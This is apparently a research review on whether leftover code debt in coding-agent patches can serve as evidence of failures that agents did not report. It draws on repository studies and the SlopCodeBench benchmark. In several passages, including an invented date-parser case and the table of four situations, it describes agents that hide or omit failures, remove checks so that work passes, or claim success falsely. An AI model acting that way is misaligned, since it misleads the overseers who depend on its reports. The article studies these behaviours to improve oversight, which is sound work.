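# Code debt as evidence of unreported failure in long coding-agent tasks

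## What code debt is and why it might reveal a failure

Coding agents are AI systems that read files, edit code and run commands over many steps to finish a software task. A developer describes a feature or a bug, and the agent works for minutes, hours or days before returning the changed code with a short closing message. Technical debt, a term much older than coding agents, means shortcomings in code that make later changes harder even though the program works today. Such code debt includes repeated blocks, functions that nothing calls, and half-built versions of a feature left beside the finished one.

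Leftover code may also be evidence of failures that an agent didn't report. If an agent fails, tries again and reports only that the work is done, the failed attempt may still be in the code, where a supervisor or a program could find it. This matters most for long tasks, because hardly anyone watches them from start to finish.

### What an agent does and what its supervisor sees

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex, a typical coding agent, works. The harness, the software around the language model, builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool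 call, which ends the turn. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. When the accumulated text grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, so by the time the model writes its closing message, the details of an early failed attempt may be gone from its input.

A trajectory is the step-by-step record of a task. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. The sessions contain about 2 million tool calls, an average of more than 100 per session.

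Few supervisors read that record. They usually have a patch, some test results and a final report instead. The patch is the difference between the code files before the agent's first step and after its last. Tests are small programs that run the code and check its output. The agent often runs some itself, but benchmark designers grade the work with tests the agent never sees. The resolve rate is the share of tasks that pass these grading tests. The final report is the agent's closing message on what it did and whether it worked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) points out that this message often becomes the main account of the work because developers rarely follow each action. Agents that resume the job in a later session also depend on such records.

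Agents can reach the same result in very different ways. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents that fixed the same bug in pytest, a Python testing tool. One took 10 steps with no failed action, while the other took 49 and repeatedly failed and recovered. Both runs get the same pass/fail grade. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) similarly argues that, in code review, a list of changed lines shows the outcome of an agent's work but not the plans, tool calls and decisions that led to it.

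An unreported failure is a failed task, or a failed part of one, that the final report does not disclose. The term covers both failures the agent had no sign of and failures it left out.

### Technical debt and its visible forms

The comparison with debt comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), an account of building software for managers of short-term securities. Ward Cunningham wrote that "shipping first time code is like going into debt". A little debt speeds development if a rewrite pays it back promptly, and every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest. He allowed that immature code may work fine and satisfy the customer completely, so debt in the original sense is not a sign that anything failed.

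The term has since widened. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, adds that debt is not limited to first-time code and that some reasons for taking it on are good. *Technical Debt*, on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, classifies debt by whether the team took it on deliberately and whether doing so was prudent or reckless. Both distinctions concern the team's intentions, which cannot be recovered by measuring the finished code.

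Measurements can detect a few visible forms of code debt. Duplicated blocks, or clones, repeat other code exactly or in structure, so a correction to one copy has to be made in all the others. Dead code is code that the program no longer uses. An abandoned implementation is a partial or superseded attempt at a function that stays in the codebase beside its replacement. It is often dead code too, though some older part of the program may still call it.

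Complexity can also build up in a few functions. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, and it rises with each branch. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats a function as highly complex when its count exceeds ten. In its example of a code-search tool, one function grew to 117 lines, with a branch for each kind of search rule inside a single loop. The benchmark computes two maintainability metrics, which are meant to predict how hard code will be to change. One measures redundant code and the other measures concentrated complexity. The section on such benchmarks gives the formulas.

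These counts miss some debt. *Beyond the 'Diff'* describes a hypothetical agent asked to speed up a product catalogue in a web application where every database request must go through one module. The agent adds a cache but fills it by querying the database directly from outside that module. The tests pass and the pages load faster. The patch contains no cloned code, dead functions or large tangle of branches, but it breaks the design that later developers will rely on.

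### Repository churn and within-run churn

Of the forms of code debt, churn needs the most care because the word has two meanings. In the classic sense, it measures how much a component changes over a period of time. Nagappan and Ball's *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* found that absolute churn predicts defects poorly, and proposed measures relative to factors such as the component's size. Studies of AI-written code mostly use a narrower definition. *Will It Survive?* (2026) explains that GitClear, a company that analyses code changes, counts lines as churn if developers revert or update them less than two weeks after writing them.

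Both are repository churn because they concern code that someone has already committed, meaning saved to the project's shared history. Anyone with access to that history can compute them, but only after the weeks have passed, and the result depends on the method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) lists nine choices such a study must make, including how to follow a line that moves to another file and whether a change of spacing counts. Even a sound count is ambiguous, because rewriting can also repay debt. Cunningham's team had rewritten the mature parts of its program many times and regarded this as repaying debt.

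Within-run churn is code that an agent writes and then overwrites or deletes during the same task. If an agent writes a function of 60 lines, deletes it and writes one of 20, the final patch contains only the 20 lines. Recovering the churn requires the trajectory, and it takes some work because trajectories usually record the tool calls and not the state of the files after each one. Shu and colleagues label each write "survived" if it lasts to the end of the run and "reverted" if a later write to the same file overwrites it.

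Baumann and colleagues replayed every recorded edit in their sessions and tagged each line by its origin. Of all the code that agents produced, 59.4% survived into the developers' commits, agents overwrote 8.1%, and people deleted 29.8%. Agents typically overwrote their code after a user had objected and asked for a different version, so the 8.1% is not a count of failures that agents caught on their own. The data also miss some of the worst cases, because when a user throws away everything an agent made, the session log never reaches the public repository.

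### An invented example

Suppose a company's program imports invoices from suppliers, and a developer asks an agent to make it read the invoice dates. The agent writes a function, `read_date`, that recognises dates such as 2026-03-04. It runs the tests, and two fail because some suppliers write "4 March 2026". The agent adds a table of month names and edits the function twice more, but one test still fails. It then writes a new function, `parse_invoice_date`, in a separate file, using a date library and a second copy of the month table. Now every test passes. The agent connects the import program to the new function but doesn't delete `read_date`. Its final report reads: "I added invoice date parsing. All tests pass."

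The patch now contains an abandoned implementation, which is also dead code, and a duplicated month table. Both are residue, meaning code in the final patch that the task did not need. The two intermediate versions of `read_date` are within-run churn and do not appear in the patch. There is no repository churn yet, but there will be if a colleague finds the old function next week and deletes it.

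If the agent had run one more command to delete `read_date` before finishing, the patch would look clean, even though the history behind it would be almost identical. The leftover code also doesn't show whether the second parser reads every date correctly, which is what the developer most needs to know.

### What the hypothesis needs

For code debt to reveal unreported failures, four claims have to hold:

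1. Failed attempts leave residue in the code.
2. The residue survives to the final patch.
3. Other causes produce the same residue less often.
4. The final report does not already disclose the failure.

Some failed attempts never become code. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) describes runs in which a model works out several solutions in its reasoning text and implements only one. In one such run, a DeepSeek model considered a shared table for some counters but dropped it as awkward. Code metrics can't detect such attempts. They also can't detect a failed function that the agent repairs in place, which is probably more common than writing a second function beside it.

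Code from a failed attempt may also not survive because agents clean up. They often write a small script to reproduce a bug and delete it afterwards. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, use such a script as an example of work that leaves nothing in the patch. They found that in patches that passed their tests, almost none of the unneeded code came from debugging steps. They also planned, but did not run, an intervention called "revert-on-reject". The name describes the step missing from the date-parser example, which is undoing an edit once the idea behind it has failed.

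Code debt can have causes other than failure. *RepoClean* (2026) tests whether agents can remove obsolete code from a repository. Even with explicit instructions to clean up, one agent kept an outdated method for saving an object's state and added a new method for restoring it, where the reference solution removed the old one. Dead code can therefore stay in a project without any failed attempt by the agent. Churn within a run can also occur without failure. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), agents were asked to refactor programs that were already clean. On small programs, the number of lines they changed before they first stopped was between 8 and 31 times the program's original length. On larger Java programs, it was between about half and nine tenths of the original length.

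How much rival causes matter is a question of ratios. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an unreported failure after finding residue are the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(residue | unreported failure) / P(residue | no unreported failure).

If, for example, one task in ten hides a failure, and residue appears in 40% of those tasks and 20% of the rest, the ratio of the two rates is 2, and a task with residue has an 18% chance of hiding a failure. A supervisor could use that to decide which patches to read first, but it would not justify an accusation. If residue were equally common in both groups, the ratio would be 1, and finding residue would leave the chance at 10%, however ugly the code.

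The last claim is about how much the evidence adds for someone who already has the final report. An oversight signal is a measurement that helps a supervisor decide which agent work to inspect or stop. If the agent has already written that two date formats still fail, a metric that indicates the same problem adds little. Honest reporting is also distinct from task success. Yang and colleagues observe that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately and can describe successful work inaccurately.

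### Four situations behind the same code

The date-parser patch, which leaves `read_date` in place, is consistent with at least four situations. "Noticed" here means only that an error or a failing check appeared in the trajectory and the agent's later text or actions responded to it.

| Situation | The second parser | The final report | Unreported failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure not noticed | Swaps day and month for British suppliers; no test covers this | Success | Yes |
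| Failure noticed and omitted | Fails on two-digit years; the agent saw the error and removed the check | Success | Yes |
| Failure disclosed | Fails on two-digit years | States that two-digit years still fail | No |
| Abandoned attempt, then real success | Reads every date correctly | Success | No |

The residue is identical in all four rows, so a supervisor has to tell them apart using new tests of the second parser, the trajectory, or the wording of the report. The two unreported failures also need different remedies. Better tests would expose the swapped dates. The removed check calls for honest reporting, and the trajectory already contains proof of the removal.

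The hypothesis is weakest for failures that the agent did not notice. Yang and colleagues describe a real case in which a user reported missing database tables. The agent added calls to create them and stated that the tables would now exist by the time they were needed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent found only when challenged that its routine discarded every database command, because each one began with a comment. Nothing had prompted the agent to make a second attempt before it made that claim, so there was no reason for the code to contain an abandoned first one.

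Likewise, in the date-parser example, `read_date` exists because the agent detected a failure and worked around it. The swapped days and months produced no leftover code. Such code could only be indirect evidence of the swap, since tasks that force an agent to start again may also be the tasks in which it misses something else.

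## What public and company repositories show

Most of the evidence about debt in AI-written code comes from repositories. Researchers count the flaws in committed code or follow its lines through later commits, and compare it with human code where they can. They usually have no record of the run that produced the code, so they couldn't tell which of the date-parser patch's four possible histories was true.

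### Issues in AI-authored commits

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) analysed 302,579 commits from 6,299 public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They counted a commit as AI-authored only when its metadata identified an AI tool through a bot account, the tool's email address or a "Co-authored-by" line. The five tools with enough commits to compare were GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin.

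They looked for issues using static analysis, in which a program checks code against a list of rules without running it. They checked the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files before and after each commit, and attributed an issue to the commit if it was new and on a changed line. They then looked for the same issue in the latest version of the repository by matching the rule, the warning message and the surrounding code.

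In the October 2026 revision of the paper, 27,677 of the commits (9.1%) add at least one issue. The share ranges from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. These 27,677 commits add 484,366 issues, an average of more than 17 each. Code smells, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it, account for 89.3% of the issues, correctness issues for 6.0%, and security issues for 4.7%.

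Some of the smells look like leftover code. The most common rules about unused variables, arguments and imports account for about 14% of all issues. An unused import may remain from an approach the agent abandoned, or it may never have been needed.

The most common smell is a broad exception handler, which catches every error whatever its cause. In ArchiveBox, a web-archiving program, Claude Code wrote a routine that reads a metadata file and does nothing if the read fails. Such handlers can make oversight harder by keeping a fault out of test results and logs, and the agent may not notice the fault either.

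Static analysis sometimes exposes a failure directly. In Firecrawl, a web-scraping tool, Devin added a call that passes on a variable named `cache`, which did not exist in that function, so the program would crash whenever it reached the call. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later, though a static check could have found it on the first day. The rule that catches this fault detects undefined variables, not duplication, dead code or abandoned implementations. Correctness issues of any kind turned up in only 1,650 commits, about one in 180.

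Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version. This share hardly depends on the issue's age. It was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months, with 28.2% and 19.4% for the two groups in between. This may mean that developers remove most issues early and leave the rest alone, but the age groups also come from different mixes of projects. An issue counts as gone if someone deletes or rewrites the whole file, so its disappearance doesn't mean that anyone noticed it. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that about 86% were real problems and that the automatic tracking was right about survival in about 85% of cases.

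AI-authored commits removed 439,817 code smells, about 7,000 more than they added. The true number removed may be higher, because the sample leaves out commits that only delete code. But AI-authored commits added about one and a half security issues for each one they fixed.

### Attribution to AI and the human baseline

Liu and colleagues did not compare these rates with human code, so it is unclear whether 9.1% is high or low. They left out the comparison because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so a sample of supposedly human commits would include some AI-assisted work. Their labels for AI commits are reliable, though. Of 100 AI-attributed commits they inspected, 99 were correctly labeled, and the other was in a repository that no longer existed.

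The amount of untraced AI use is unknown but probably large. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests at 224 organisations with AI projects by the end of the study period. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. The 17% is a minimum, because the methods detect only AI use that leaves a mark.

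Labels can also overstate how much of the work an agent did. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged pull requests that a widely used dataset, AIDev, attributes to agents. The agent alone had made the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, an agent and a person had shared the work in 21.8%, and a person had done it in 6.2%. Both kinds of error mix agent and human work within the groups being compared, so a study that finds no difference may have missed a real one. Benchmarks avoid this problem because the agent writes all the code, which allowed Orlanski and colleagues to compare agents' programs with human repositories.

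### Reverts and rewritten lines

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) did use a human baseline. He followed 26,283 merged pull requests, from five agents and from human developers, for 90 days. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents are now old versions. For each pull request, he searched the messages of later commits to the file it had changed most for signs of a revert, which is a commit that undoes an earlier one.

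| Author | Pull requests opened | Share merged | Median lines changed | Merged work with a revert in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| Human developers | 4,027 | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |

Compared with human changes, the odds of a revert were half as high for Codex and about 1.3 times as high for Devin. The other three agents did not differ measurably from people. The method is rough because it can also count reverts of someone else's change to the same busy file, which may be why even the human rate is above one in ten. It also misses faulty code that someone rewrites instead of reverting.

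In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating Autonomous Coding Agents for Code Refactoring and Maintainability*, Joshi (2026) looked at smaller changes, comparing 321,986 pull requests by agents and people in four programming languages. Code that agents had modified was more likely to contain smells after merging, but the median changes in maintainability metrics were broadly similar. Over the next two months, developers or agents returned to the agent-modified regions more often, for reasons that were hardly visible in the median metrics.

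An earlier Delft study by Popescu and colleagues checked commits after three days, one week and three weeks. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, human commits kept all their added lines more often than commits by any of the agents studied, though the differences were small.

The reason for a change matters more here than the number of changes. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed every line added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026 and classified the reason for each commit that later changed or deleted one. Their main measure is the hazard ratio, here the rate at which agents' lines were changed divided by the rate for human lines. For changes of any kind, the ratio was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so the two rates may well be equal. For corrective changes, it was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug-fixing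 commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines.

A bug fix after merging suggests that a fault got past the tests, the review and any report that came with the code. This makes the rate of fixes the repository result closest to the question of unreported failure, but it is sensitive to how fixes are identified. Rahman and colleagues repeated the design on their own 215 repositories and got a corrective hazard ratio of 0.68 when they identified fixes by keywords in commit messages, and 1.37 when they used language models. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1. After they corrected for the models' labelling errors, about one in four modifying commits was a fix, for agents' code and human code alike.

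### A company that doubled its output

Companies can often observe AI use directly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their productivity with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

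The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the period. In the two weeks after merging AI-authored work, authors were not noticeably more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It also counts against the idea that the extra code was mostly broken.

The study provides less evidence about debt. At the usage levels of April 2026, AI use was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, so reverts were a smaller share of the total. Bug-fix pull requests rose more than the total, to 2.6 times as many, but the researchers could not tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones.

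Human review declined in the same months. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. He and colleagues argue that if lenient review had let more defective code through, the number of reverts would have risen. That is reasonable for faults that soon crash a service, but a duplicate function or an unused parser doesn't cause a crash, so people have little reason to revert it.

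### Trends before and after AI tools

*GenAI's Hidden Cost* (Niemeyer and Wessel, 2026) applied an interrupted time series to 1,091 open-source Python repositories. This method estimates the trend before an event, here the spread of generative AI, and tests whether the trend changes afterwards. Code debt began to grow faster in small and medium projects. In large projects it stayed stable, while architectural debt fell faster than before and design debt rose.

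This design uses each project as its own baseline, which controls for lasting differences between projects. It does not control for other changes during the same years, and a project-wide trend can't show which commits an AI tool wrote.

The same limits apply to much of the work by GitClear, which has published the best-known series on duplication and churn. GitClear sells code analytics to software teams, so it has a commercial interest in the problems it measures. Its latest report, with the toolmaker GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), duplication has risen 81% from pre-AI levels. The report counts five or more consecutive meaningful lines that repeat as a duplicate. Moved code, which GitClear treats as a sign of reuse, is down 70%. Changes to code more than a year old have fallen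 74% since 2023.

Churn rose much less. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, told LeadDev it was encouraging that churn had increased "only somewhat". The report also finds 47% more "error masking", meaning code that catches or suppresses errors without examining their cause. This is consistent with the broad exception handlers that Liu and colleagues often found. But only a quarter of commits were AI-assisted, so the figures describe software development in these years as a whole, not agents' output specifically.

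GitClear's earlier figures are still quoted but are now mainly of historical interest. GitClear (2024) warned of rising churn, based on 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. The next edition, *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), used 211 million lines and reported that copied code had overtaken moved code for the first time. According to GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, copied code rose from 8% to 18% between 2021 and 2025, while moved code fell from 25% to under 10%. These reports could not identify AI-written code. They compared the periods before and after Copilot arrived, as *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out.

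The finding on duplication has some separate support. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes an analysis of the AIDev pull requests in which agents' code tended to contain more redundancy than human code.

For a January 2026 study, GitClear measured AI use through the tools' own interfaces. The heaviest users produced nine times as much churn as non-users, but also four to ten times as much durable code. Their churn per unit of durable code was therefore about 0.9 to 2.25 times that of non-users. GitClear cautions that the gap in output partly reflects who uses AI most.

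### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from pooling agents. The revert rates for Codex and Devin are on opposite sides of the human rate, so an average over "AI code" depends mostly on how many pull requests each agent contributed. Codex opened almost two thirds of the agents' pull requests in Kraishan's sample. Users also choose the agent and the task, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking. A team that gives Codex small, well-specified jobs and Devin open-ended ones will see more reverts for Devin even if the two are equally capable.

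Projects differ even more. Xia and Miller found that the gap between agents' code and human code varied widely from one repository to the next. The gap was clearly associated with the share of pull requests that a project merged without review. For every 10 percentage points more merged this way, the rate at which later commits changed agents' lines, relative to human lines, was about 6% higher. The difference Niemeyer and Wessel found between small and large projects also suggests that a single average hides much of the variation.

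Agents and people also tend to work in different repositories, so differences between projects can look like differences between authors when the data are pooled. Rahman and colleagues show this by repeating an approximate version of the Delft survival test on their own data. Across all repositories, 77.2% of Cursor's lines were unchanged after three weeks, compared with 81.8% for Claude Code, 91.7% for people and 96.1% for Copilot. When they compared each agent only with people in the same repositories, only Copilot's code still differed from human code, and it lasted longer.

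Then there is the size of the change. Kraishan measures churn for a pull request as

churn = 100 × (follow-up commits to its most-changed file) / (lines it changed).

The median number of follow-up commits per 100 lines was 5.3 for human pull requests and 0.5 for Claude Code ones, although the difference in the raw number of follow-up commits was negligible. Pull request size alone could produce a gap this large. If three commits followed every pull request, a human one of median size (52 lines) would have 5.8 per 100 lines, and a Claude Code one of median size (495 lines) would have 0.6. Dividing by size makes sense if each line is a separate chance for something to go wrong, but it is misleading if follow-up commits depend mostly on the task or on how often the file is changed.

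Counting lines creates a similar problem. One pull request supplied 41.7% of the Devin lines that Rahman and colleagues studied, and developers later changed few of those lines. A comparison across repositories gave three hazard ratios for Devin, each correct for its own way of counting: 0.90 when every line counted equally, 1.19 when every pull request did, and 1.56 when the unit was a block of consecutive lines.

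Large samples can also make such estimates look more certain than they are. A single commit often changes hundreds of lines in one repository, so these lines are not independent observations. Rahman and colleagues found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across repositories when they treated lines as independent, but in only 3 when they accounted for the grouping of lines by repository, no more than they would expect by chance.

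### Selection by merging

Post-merge studies can follow only accepted work. In Kraishan's sample, maintainers merged about 24,000 of the agents' 33,596 pull requests, so more than a quarter drop out before the 90-day follow-up begins. The unmerged share ranges from 17% for Codex to 57% for Copilot. Some of these pull requests were duplicates or unwanted features, but others failed, and a test of the hypothesis would need to include those failures.

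Some selection happens even earlier, when users discard an agent's work before it reaches a public repository. Baumann and colleagues' data also have this gap. If two tools perform equally well, but users of one discard bad attempts before opening a pull request and users of the other discard them afterwards, the first tool will have a higher merge rate.

The strictness of review before merging also varies. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% early in the study to about 12% in February 2026, close to the human rate of 14%. Across the projects that merged some pull requests unreviewed, the rate for agents was 25% for bug fixes, 41% for refactoring and 69% for tests. At He and colleagues' company, human review became rarer over much the same period. Two studies of merged code may therefore cover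 code that was reviewed with quite different strictness.

Selection can weaken the relationship between residue and failure that the hypothesis depends on. In a hypothetical set of 100 patches, 30 hide a failure. Residue appears in 15 of those 30 (50%) and in 14 of the 70 sound patches (20%). It is 2.5 times as common in the failing patches, which would make it a useful signal.

Suppose that untidy code makes reviewers look more closely, so they reject 12 of the 15 failing patches with residue but only 5 of the 15 without it. They also reject 2 sound patches with residue. Among the merged patches, residue then appears in 3 of 13 failures (23%) and 12 of 68 sound patches (18%), so the ratio drops to 1.3. Reviewers have already used residue to catch most of the failures that contained it, so someone who studied only merged code would wrongly conclude that it is almost useless as a signal.

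The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If reviewers reject untidy patches whether or not they work, and rarely notice failures, review will remove a lot of residue from the merged code without changing the ratio much. Determining which happens would require data on rejected patches, including whether each one worked.

### Missing trajectories and final reports

A repository contains neither the agent's trajectory nor its final report, so even complete data on rejected patches would leave two of the hypothesis's claims untested. Without the trajectory, there is no record of churn within a run.

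Repository churn is weak evidence of unreported failure. When Devin later modified its own merged code, the median delay after the merge was 2.8 days. Rahman and colleagues compared 20 of these modifications with the original pull requests. Seven continued the same feature or fix, seven were the next item in a planned series of similar changes, and six were later maintenance. Even the first seven may have been ordinary follow-up work rather than repairs. A two-week churn count would not distinguish between these kinds of changes.

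The agent's final report is also missing, though many pull requests have a written description that may repeat what the agent told its user. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Kraishan checked whether these descriptions disclosed the problems the two studies counted. The undefined variable in Firecrawl shows that Devin's change was faulty, but not whether Devin ever ran the function, saw it crash, or told anyone that it was untested.

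## Benchmarks in which agents extend their own code

Benchmarks remove doubt about who wrote the code. They also avoid the selection problem in repository data, because no reviewer removes failed work from the sample. Some benchmarks make an agent extend its own code repeatedly. Hidden tests grade each step, so researchers can compare code quality with whether the code works.

### How SlopCodeBench works

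SlopCodeBench, by Orlanski and colleagues, has 36 programming problems with 196 checkpoints in total, three to eight per problem. Each checkpoint extends the specification of the one before. The code-search problem, for instance, begins with a command-line tool that finds exact text and regular expressions in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and the third adds patterns with placeholders that match the structure of the code. Later checkpoints add automatic rewriting of whatever the tool finds.

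Every checkpoint follows the same steps:

1. The agent receives a specification with a few examples. It describes the program's inputs and outputs but leaves the choice of files, functions and data structures to the agent.
2. The agent works in a fresh session. It finds the code from the previous checkpoint in its folder, but the earlier conversation and command history are gone.
3. After the agent stops, hidden tests run the program and check its output, including behaviour that earlier checkpoints required.
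4. The benchmark measures the code, and the next checkpoint starts from it even if some tests failed.

The agent in the new session is in much the same position as a supervisor who has only the patch. If an earlier session abandoned an approach or missed a requirement, the agent can learn this only from the code and any notes or tests saved with it.

The benchmark reports three main pass rates. The strict rate counts a checkpoint only if the program passes all of its tests, including those for earlier checkpoints. The isolated rate leaves out the earlier tests, and the core rate covers only the tests of the main functions. GPT-5.5, the best agent in the May 2026 version of the paper, had a core rate of 66.8%, an isolated rate of 28.1% and a strict rate of 14.8%. So at about half of all checkpoints, the main functions worked but some other required behaviour did not, which is a kind of failure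 an agent can easily miss in its closing report.

### Complexity mass, erosion and verbosity

The erosion score measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few large functions. It starts from the complexity mass of each function *f*:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC is cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is the number of source lines. Because of the square root, a function four times as long has only twice the mass. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds ten:

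erosion = (sum of mass(f) over functions with CC(f) > 10) / (sum of mass(f) over all functions)

For example, a program might have three functions with complexities of 12, 4 and 4 and lengths of 64, 16 and 16 lines. The first has a mass of 12 × √64 = 96, and the other two each have a mass of 4 × √16 = 16. Only the first function exceeds the limit, so erosion is 96/128 = 0.75.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are redundant in one of two ways:

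verbosity = (lines that break a rule or belong to a clone) / (all lines of code)

The rules describe wasteful patterns, such as hand-written code for finding the larger of two numbers when Python has a built-in function for it. A line that matches a rule and also belongs to a clone counts once. If 20 of 100 lines match rules, 15 belong to clones and 5 do both, verbosity is 0.30.

Neither formula has a term for dead code or abandoned implementations. Suppose the agent in the example leaves behind an unused function with a complexity of 4 and a length of 16 lines. The total mass rises from 128 to 144, and erosion improves from 0.75 to 0.67. The unused function raises verbosity only if it resembles other code closely enough to count as a clone, or has a high share of lines that break the rules. A superseded date parser written in a different style from its replacement could easily meet neither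 condition.

Erosion also depends on how the code is divided into functions. If the agent splits the 64-line function into two halves with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion drops to zero, although every branch remains.

### Growth over successive checkpoints

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 agents. Erosion rose during 77% of trajectories, and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In a command-line tool that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for managing hardware resources, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version read the user's options with a standard Python library. By the end, the agent had replaced the library call with its own loop, with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

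Most of the growth in verbosity came from copying. Duplicated structure rose by 96%, while the density of rule violations rose by only 0.3%. Agents apparently didn't write individual lines more carelessly as they went on, but they kept adding variants of existing code.

The human baseline covers up to 30 commits from each of 473 Python repositories. Average erosion was 0.34 in the human repositories and 0.68 at the agents' checkpoints, and average verbosity was 0.19 and 0.44, respectively. Erosion increased in 53% of the human repositories with enough data, compared with 77% of agent trajectories. The difference was much smaller for verbosity, which increased in 68% of human repositories and 75.5% of agent trajectories, so code written by people also tends to become more repetitive with age.

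The scores themselves are easier to compare than their growth rates. Erosion in agents' code grew about five times as much per checkpoint as erosion in human code did per sampled commit, but a checkpoint adds a whole set of features, while sampled commits may be a day or a year apart. High scores can also reflect a project's policy. The Transformers library, for example, keeps a separate implementation for each family of AI models, and its verbosity is 0.45, just above the agents' average.

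### Results for newer models

In November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page listed 34 runs. It did not yet include two of the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The table shows a selection of the runs, with GPT-5.5 for comparison.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Strict solve rate | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
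| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 15.3% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GLM 5.3 | Extra high | 12.2% | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |

The best strict rate has risen only slightly, with GPT-6 Astra passing 32 of the 196 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5. Its verbosity of 0.16 is below the human average, so agents' code is no longer always highly verbose. Astra's erosion is still well above the human level.

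Across these models, there is no obvious link between how clean the code is and how well it works. GPT-6 Sol at medium effort had the highest erosion of all 34 runs and the second-highest strict rate. More reasoning effort lowered erosion for all three models that appear twice in the table, but the strict rate rose for Astra and fell for Sol and Opus 5.5.

### What happens when agents are asked for cleaner code

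Orlanski and colleagues also tested whether instructions could prevent the decline. Their baseline prompt told the agent to solve the whole specification and said it didn't need to do anything else. An "anti-slop" prompt asked for clean code and told the agent to avoid things such as oversized functions, long if/else chains, heavy nesting and unusual defensive checks. A "plan-first" prompt asked the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then improve its structure. The last column gives the strict rates as numbers of checkpoints.

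| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed, of 196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Baseline | 0.64 | 0.46 | 22 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 22 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | Baseline | 0.51 | 0.33 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | Baseline | 0.49 | 0.32 | 29 |
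| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 16 |

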